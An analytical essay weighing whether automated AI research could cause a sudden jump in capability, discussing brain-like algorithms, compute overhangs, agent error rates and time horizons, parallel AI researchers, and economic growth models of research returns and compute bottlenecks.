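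Byrnes starts from the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body, and humans have used that same design, unmodified, for farming, physics and space flight. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

The comparison with children showed that efficient learning is possible, but the brain's method may be too complex to find soon. The genome has room for twenty separate inventions, each of which might take years to work out, and neuroscientists still disagree about what the layers of the cortex do. Culture may also explain some of what people can do. *Limits to Learning* draws on the work of Joseph Henrich, who argues that people owe much of their success to knowledge built up over generations.

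Byrnes also thinks that the algorithm would need only about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A rough estimate for everything a human brain computes in a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest known training run used over a thousand times as many, so compute would not hold back anyone who had an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Byrnes's claim that the algorithm could run on a gaming chip is harder to believe. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, a network the size of the brain would take up 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of such a chip. It could fit only if Byrnes is right that most of this detail is unnecessary.

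The first working version might also be much less efficient than the brain. If it needed a thousand times as much compute, training it would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the largest training run so far. Ryan Greenblatt, who has debated the point with Byrnes, expects a company with a huge cluster to train an inefficient version first. He thinks this version could automate large parts of AI research, and that it would arrive more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

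Their main disagreement is about how much research lies between the first useful version and superintelligence. In 2025, Byrnes guessed 30 person-years at most. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* contrasts his view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which 330,000 AI researchers think 57 times as fast as people. They would do about 1.6 million person-years of research in a month, and Byrnes asks what all that work would consist of.

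He expects so little work because by the time a brain-like system could do anything that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed to overtake people. Language models pick up human knowledge by imitation, so they are useful long before they can work things out well for themselves, but a brain-like system would have to reach understanding on its own. Between the 15th and the 40th hour of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch, went from strong human play to slightly better than the best human.

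But Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range, and the earlier ones, which relied on human games and rules of thumb, got quite close to the top. In this analogy, today's language models are the earlier programs, so they would take over much human work before the new method arrived. Greenblatt adds that developers could mix human text into the training of a brain-like system, which would make weak versions useful sooner and spread the rise in capability over a longer time. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder such a system rather than help it, and no experiment settles the question.

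In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from a well-tuned transformer itself, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to better data, methods for handling long texts and software tuned for particular chips. He takes the small gain from algorithms as evidence that researchers approach the limits of a new method quickly, in which case a brain-like one shouldn't need decades of refinement.

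As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, down from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimised software and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to the right total, but they are guesses, and Byrnes does not consider the analogy strong evidence. Even by his estimates, better algorithms and software together reduced the cost by a factor of 12.5 over seven years.

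The weakest part of the case is his belief that language models will fall short, which he states without defending. He expects them to level off around existing human knowledge because they learn by imitating it. But this year AI has proved theorems that no person had, which is evidence against his view in fields where a computer can check the answer. Whether language models will level off in other fields is still an open question. If they became superintelligent first, a brain-like method would come too late to cause the jump.

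### How new methods arrive

Developers adopted linear attention gradually. Moonshot tried it in a mid-sized model, scaled that up while keeping full attention in a quarter of the layers, and then replaced those layers too. At each stage, users got a somewhat better or cheaper model. *Priming* describes a way for developers to build a hybrid from a transformer they have already trained.

We might expect the same of brain-like AI, because evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful or at least harmless, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm must have worked to some extent. Engineers may assemble the parts in a different order, though, and may have nothing that works until the last part is in place, as can happen when someone copies a modern steam engine piece by piece.

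A new architecture also has to compete with transformers, which thousands of engineers have been tuning for years. Byrnes accepts that optimisation can make a hasty first implementation perhaps 20 times as efficient. A method with a twentyfold advantage in principle might therefore only match transformers in its first tests, on chips designed with transformers in mind. Outsiders would see it pull ahead over months as the code improved.

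Small experiments can also hide an advantage that appears only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. This makes a large company more likely than a small group with a few chips to recognise a breakthrough. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says scale dependence could be part of a plausible case for or against a software-driven explosion. Researchers who need huge experiments to tell good ideas from bad can test only a few ideas a year. But a company that already owns a huge cluster may be able to make several large gains.

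### The overhang argument

However long it takes to show that a new method works, developers could then switch their existing chips to it almost immediately. A stock of computing power much larger than the new method needs is called an overhang. It is the main reason to think that a better algorithm could cause a jump even if algorithms improve gradually.

Suppose researchers could train a human-level system with 3 × 10²³ operations. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips running at 30% of their top speed, could perform those operations in 11 minutes. Real training would take longer, because a system whose next learning step depends on the previous one can't split its training across a million chips. Byrnes guesses it would take a couple of weeks. If each copy then needed one H100 to run, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could support 20 million copies. Developers could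 instead use the spare capacity to run a larger network. A sudden thousandfold gain in efficiency would equal 2.8 years of progress at the earlier trend of twelvefold a year.

A long data shortage would make the overhang bigger. Chips would keep accumulating while existing methods produced smaller and smaller gains from them, and whoever found a way around the shortage could use the whole stock. A new method might not suit today's chips, which would shrink the usable stock, though a large enough gain in efficiency would make up for that.

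A new method can use the compute overhang only if it is already efficient. If its first version needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations, training it once would take a leading company's largest cluster and leave little compute to spare. The overhang would then grow only as fast as researchers reduced the requirement. If they cut it by a factor of ten each year, they would need three years to reach the brain's level, and AI would improve very quickly throughout, but in many steps. For a single leap, either the first working version has to be close to the brain's efficiency or the remaining research has to take weeks.

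## Reliable agents and large teams of agents

Millions of AI agents might do years of research in weeks if they could work without a person checking every step. They can't yet do that, partly because small mistakes add up over a long task. Agents that made far fewer mistakes, or corrected more of them, could take over much of AI research without a new architecture.

### How errors compound

Suppose that at each step an agent has a probability e of making a mistake that ruins the task, and that the mistakes are independent of one another. Its chance of completing n steps is then

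(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error per step | Steps at even odds | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would raise the success rate on a 1,000-step job from one in 23,000 to more than one in three. Scores on ten-token answers rose suddenly for the same reason, and the effect is far larger over 1,000 steps. This is the main argument for a threshold. A company can't give a job to an agent that nearly always fails at it, but it might stop supervising the agent once it nearly always succeeds.

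The threshold is sharp only for jobs of the same length, though. If the error rate halves every six months, the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing doubles every six months. A company whose projects range from 50 steps to 50,000 would then hand them over to agents gradually, across about five years. A sudden change would require either that most of the valuable work be of similar length or that a single improvement cut errors by a large factor.

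### The half-life model

Nobody can count the steps in a real task very precisely. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) therefore measures length in human working time, as METR's time horizons do, and proposes that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of it. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

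Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. The longest task that it completes with probability p is

t = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is a 69th of it. An agent that is 50% reliable on ten-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks under nine minutes. It would need about 18 months to become 99% reliable on ten-hour tasks if its horizons doubled every three months, and about three and a half years if they doubled every seven months.

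Measured horizons are further apart than this. For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compares with those of earlier models. The ratio is 5.5, where a constant risk would give about 3. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, which can be written as

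S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's original model. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls over the course of the task. One of these analyses, by Hamilton, puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. For a ten-hour 50% horizon, the formula gives:

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 h 13 min | 9 minutes | 6% |
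| 0.9 | 2 h 50 min | 5 minutes | 9% |
| 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |

So an agent with a lower κ finishes more of the very long tasks but is less dependable on short ones. The 99% column is a long extrapolation, and its half-second figure for people is clearly wrong, since professionals can work for longer than that without a mistake. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

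### Repairing mistakes

One possible reason for a falling risk is that agents notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the task length at which it has even odds of success rises from 69 steps to 693. If it fixed 99% of its errors, that length would be almost 7,000 steps. Better checking can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete as much as making fewer mistakes can. Checking might also improve faster, because a coding agent can run tests and return to a saved version of the code. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

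A model's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a long calculation, so the models only had to carry it out. A model became more likely to make errors when the text it was reading included its own earlier errors. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before each answer largely did.

However, differences between tasks can also produce a falling risk, so it doesn't prove that agents repair anything. If half the tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk, about 26% of attempts fail in the first hour. In the fourth hour, only about 8% of the remaining attempts fail, because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed. The risk within each task never changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that results from many different tasks can't separate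 this sorting effect from real improvement during a task.

METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. No number of attempts would have taken it much beyond two-thirds of the tasks. If each failure were an independent slip, ten attempts with a 50% chance of success would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Retrying and careful checking can make an agent dependable at what it can already do, but a more capable model is needed for the tasks it always fails.

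### How far horizons have risen

METR measures time horizons using software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. Chan and colleagues report that the doubling time has shortened from seven months to about three since 2024. They calculate that if the faster trend continues, agents would be able to complete tasks several months long by mid-2028.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly time horizons overtook her forecast. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and she expected the record to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, reached about 12 hours. But the 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In May METR began warning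 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between human testers could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

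A tenfold rise in time horizon can also mean different amounts of progress at different points. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A small gain in ability could cause a sudden rise in the 2-to-30-minute range, so a sharp turn in the graph is not enough to identify a jump in ability.

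METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models did worst on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, after evaluating Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

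### Reliability in real work

An AI agent's work can pass an automatic test and still not be good enough to use. Parker Whitfill and colleagues asked the maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs and requests. The maintainers rejected half of them, for reasons such as poor code quality or breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). An agent that passed the automatic test 80% of the time might therefore produce acceptable work only 40% of the time.

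Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The widest reported gap is between models' time horizons on benchmarks and their horizons on AI companies' internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons OpenAI and Google published for their internal work with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of 1 September 2026, Naam's benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure. OpenAI's internal horizon is therefore about 12 minutes.

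Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks, as Naam discusses. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If 15% of requests are impossible because they are badly specified, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. In Ord's model, this shortens its measured horizon by a factor of almost four. If 19% are impossible, the factor is 18. Naam's benchmark horizons are also converted from a capabilities index, so they could be wrong by a large factor. But METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole, so at least part of the gap is probably real.

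Whether reliability is keeping pace with capability depends on the measure. METR finds very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons, which suggests that the length of tasks agents can complete 80% of the time is growing about as fast as the length they can complete half the time. In February 2026, however, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on several aspects of reliability, including consistency between runs and how well they handled small changes to a task. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. If so, agents could become capable of much longer tasks before they are reliable enough to do short ones unsupervised.

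### Twenty million researchers

Once an agent can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the tokens that a company can generate in a day by the tokens that a day of research requires. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. This gives

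10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present models. Using all of this capacity for research would leave none for customers. Better agents might also think for much longer, but even if each needed 100 times as many tokens for a day's research, which is beyond the range Chan and colleagues allow, OpenAI could still run 200,000 of them.

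### Work that can't be split

A workforce thousands of times larger doesn't make research thousands of times faster. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the limit. If a share s of a job has to be done in sequence and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose 20 million agents replace 2,000 people, making the workforce 10,000 times larger. Research becomes only ten times faster if 10% of the work is sequential, and 99 times faster if 1% is.

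This underrates AI workers in one respect, because they can also do the sequential part faster. METR finds that agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete. A project might take a human team 100 days, with 90 days of work that can be divided, 8 days of sequential thinking and 2 days of waiting for experiments. With 10,000 times as many workers, it would take about 10 days. If they also thought eight times as fast, it would take about three days, two of them spent waiting for experiments.

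*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell's (2026) summary of his paper on the subject, argues that the usual economic models of research neglect the limits on doing research in parallel. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

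He therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, which is anything that lets more researchers work on a problem at the same time. Examples include a simulator of the factory, in which engineers could try many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. Whether an AI-driven acceleration could sustain itself would then depend partly on how fast this technology improves.

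Two obstacles stand out in AI research. Some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to coordinate, which means avoiding repeated work, learning from one another's results and deciding which directions deserve more effort. Agents should find coordination easier than people do, since a new copy can start with everything another copy knows. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain when AI replaces human researchers, but the number of agents that can usefully work together would still be finite.

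Identical agents can also make the same errors, which makes combining their judgements less useful. Suppose an agent judges a research idea correctly 80% of the time. If 11 agents made independent errors, a majority vote would be right almost 99% of the time. If they all made the same errors, the vote would still be right only 80% of the time. Trammell considers the similarity between copies a severe limitation at present, though he thinks developers could eventually make agents more varied than a human team. He also points out that AI could speed up research without adding more agents, by developing better judgement about what to try.

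### Whether more agents can solve harder problems

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly brings speed. A larger team can solve more problems at once, but its ability to solve harder ones grows slowly and may stop growing. He compares experiments on teams of agents with the models that predict an intelligence explosion, and finds that the models assume far larger gains from extra agents than the experiments show.

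An invented example shows how such diminishing returns can arise. Suppose one agent has a one in ten chance of solving a problem of difficulty 1, and each further level of difficulty makes success ten times less likely. A million independent attempts, with a perfect way to check the answers, would have a 63% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 6. Increasing the team to a billion agents would add only three levels. A team of a million agents would gain the same three levels if it used a better model with a one in ten chance at difficulty 4. More attempts would not help if the solution required an idea that none of the copies could have.

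The largest gap in the argument is that the example leaves out cooperation. Agents can divide a proof into lemmas or build on each other's partial results, as human scientists do, and such a team might solve problems that no number of separate attempts would. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, notes that many people credit a large team of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But it is hard to tell how much of that success was due to the team rather than the model without a comparable attempt by one agent given the same total computing power.

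Naam also sees evidence of steeply diminishing returns in OpenAI's own figures. The company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. But experiments need their own chips, so their number could stay almost flat even if agents made each one much more informative. The figures suggest that extra agents don't remove the shortage of compute for experiments, but they are weaker evidence that the agents' work was useless.

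Smith doubts that the limits on teams matter much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly and steadily. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a compute bottleneck, which rules out the strongest versions of the sceptical view but not a later bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's study of Anthropic also found no strong diminishing returns so far.

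A twofold gain is weak evidence of what would happen with 10,000 times as many researchers, and so are experiments with small teams. Naam's comparison extends the small-team results to a billion agents, so at that scale his curves are as speculative as the ones he criticises. He accepts that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the results. Trammell proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would give larger and larger teams the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and record how much progress each team makes in a fixed time. The test would show the team size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination changes it.

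### How agents could loosen the limits

Reliable agents could ease the data limit by producing long, successful pieces of work for later models to learn from. Compounding errors matter most here. Suppose a developer wants a million successful attempts at tasks that take 1,000 steps and 500,000 tokens each. At an error rate of 1% per step, the developer would need about 23,000 attempts for each success, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ tokens in all. Generating those tokens at 10¹³ a day would take more than three years, compared with a little over three hours for the same number of successes at an error rate of 0.1%.

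Fewer of the more reliable agent's apparent successes would be false. If an automatic check wrongly passes one bad result in a hundred, the agent with the 1% error rate yields about 230 false successes for every real one, while the agent with the 0.1% rate yields about 60 real successes for every false one. A modest improvement per step could make a whole class of long tasks practical as training material, and training on them could make the next agent more reliable still. This is the strongest argument for a real threshold, but it applies only where the checks are good. When maintainers reject half of the code that passes the tests, the tests let through far more than one bad result in a hundred.

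Agents can ease the compute limit by finding ways to do the same training with fewer operations. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The task was unusually well suited to agents, because timing the program shows at once whether a change has helped.

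Agents could save far more compute than their thinking uses. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token performs about 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one, so a day of research at 500,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations. Cutting 1% from a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would save enough compute for 5 million such days. Testing the ideas takes much more compute than generating them. A single experiment at a thousandth of the size of that run would use as much as half a million days of an agent's thinking, so agents would save the most compute by learning to predict which experiments aren't worth running.

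## Whether automated AI research could sustain its own acceleration

If agents take over AI research, progress will probably speed up at first because there will be many more researchers. Whether it keeps speeding up is harder to say, because better AI does more research but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists had a model of these opposing effects long before AI could do research, and much of the disagreement is about which values to use in the model.

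### The growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software, so that A doubles when new software does the same job with half the compute. Let E be research effort, measured in effective researchers. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

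growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a company's research staff stays the same size. Each doubling of A then halves its growth rate, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. To keep a steady pace, the company has to double its research staff every time A doubles. Steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has likewise needed more and more researchers.

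Full automation changes this, because better software now increases research effort. If new software halves the cost of running an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If it instead halves the compute needed to train a system of a given ability, the company can train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that such a system is worth proportionally more researchers, though they call this assumption questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and so

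growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, so the condition is that r is above 1. This table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes 4.5 months and β is 1:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
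| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

AI does all the research in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the last.

### Estimating the returns

History gives a rough estimate of r. If software has improved at a constant rate for years, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

If software efficiency tripled each year while research effort doubled, r would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

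In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI. They used existing figures for how fast software efficiency had improved and publication data for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

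Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a similar comparison for Forethought in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) and estimated a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists these results with a later one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, an earlier one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and a new estimate based on the cost of running models.

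| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chess has the only central estimate below 1. It also has the best record of progress, because chess engines have been rated year after year. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume it was constant.

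Publications are also a poor measure of effort. For example, transformers rely on residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. That idea owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. This omission biases r upwards if the missing effort grew faster than the counted effort, and downwards if it grew more slowly.

A more serious problem is that AI companies were rapidly adding compute throughout this period. Some of the gains attributed to better software, such as most of the transformer's advantage, may have appeared only because training runs got larger. Chan and colleagues accept that r would then be lower if companies stopped adding compute. On the other hand, most estimates count only improvements in pre-training, so they leave out reinforcement learning and better tools for agents.

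### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly progress would accelerate if the historical estimates held after full automation. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before.

For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings. Software currently doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months or so, and they use this as the length of the first doubling. The total time is

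4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers often duplicate work. Tadepalli doesn't allow λ to go above 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months instead of 17, and software has to become about 3,900 times as efficient instead of 370 times. If λ is only 0.1 above β, the acceleration takes five years and software has to become ten billion times as efficient. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because software efficiency has physical limits, and software might well reach those limits before it improves that much.

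The starting point may be too cautious. Today's 4.5-month doublings come mostly from human researchers with AI assistance, and millions of automated researchers would presumably begin at a faster pace. But the calculation leaves out shortages of data and compute, the months a training run can take, and Trammell's limits on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. It also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability matter more than the calculation implies.

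### Whether researchers can replace compute

The most important omission is compute for experiments. In a software-driven explosion, the number of chips for testing ideas stays about the same, so progress would depend on how easily extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose compute K and research labour L matter equally at the outset, and both start at 1. A common formula for their combined output is

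F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much output rises if a company adds labour but no compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

| σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 17× | 88× | 512× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | about 250,000× | none |

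If σ is below 1, compute caps research output, however many researchers there are. A self-sustaining explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers alone could cause one, and nothing in the history of research suggests that they can. Even with the cap, at a σ of 0.9, research could become hundreds of times as productive before scarce compute stopped the acceleration.

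Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing got cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace one with the other should respond strongly to a change in their relative price. The data cover 27 company-years.

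This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that a company uses about six times as much compute per employee if wages double relative to the price of compute. That would make compute and researchers good substitutes, and the condition for an explosion would again be that r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of by the number of operations. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

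The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. The price per operation fell sharply, and companies used far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But a realistic test of a new idea also became larger each year. The cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments, as they would if there were no substitute. Better algorithms don't relieve this shortage. They make experiments more efficient, but they improve the final training run by the same proportion, so the experiments have to keep up with a better model.

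Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether researchers need near-full-size experiments. Researchers can often use small runs to predict how a familiar design will behave at a larger scale, which is how scaling laws work. Small runs are less reliable for new designs. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

The data can't settle the matter, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimates suggest almost the reverse, with only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute going to final training runs that year. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time, but if the ratio changed,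 both estimates could be wrong.

The second estimate is especially fragile. A fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, even though it is one of the two inputs whose effect Whitfill and Wu want to measure. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, which largely guarantees a close fit. They acknowledge that this result "could be badly wrong".

### Getting more from each experiment

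Chan, Davidson and their colleagues suggest several ways around a shortage of compute. Researchers could make better predictions from small experiments, use software progress to reduce the compute each experiment needs, choose approaches that need less compute, or look for improvements that don't need experiments, such as faster code.

The most promising of these is probably better prediction. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of useful experiments is

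x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is the gain from using small runs to predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs at a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth, x rises tenfold and so does the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. If AI keeps getting better at this kind of prediction, x grows along with A, and the ceiling on research output keeps rising. But each tenfold increase means relying on experiments that are ten times smaller, and these become less informative about methods that work best at scale.

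Companies might also change the kind of research they do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that recent advances may favour large training runs because companies were planning larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

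Ho and Whitfill examined an intermediate case in which σ is exactly 1. There is no ceiling, but only labour's share of the spending counts towards the loop, so the condition becomes

(1 − compute's share) × r > 1

OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59% of the two combined. A broader calculation that includes staff paid in stock gives about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds. Adjusting for that share lowers their estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. For progress to keep accelerating, r before the adjustment would have to be above 3, which is near the top of the interval for language models.

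They also made a rough estimate from OpenAI's inputs. Each year, its compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency had improved about threefold. With compute weighted at two-thirds, these figures give an r of 0.96, slightly below 1 even before the adjustment for fixed compute. The estimate leaves out ideas that OpenAI borrowed from elsewhere. Including outside research would raise r if that research grew more slowly than OpenAI did.

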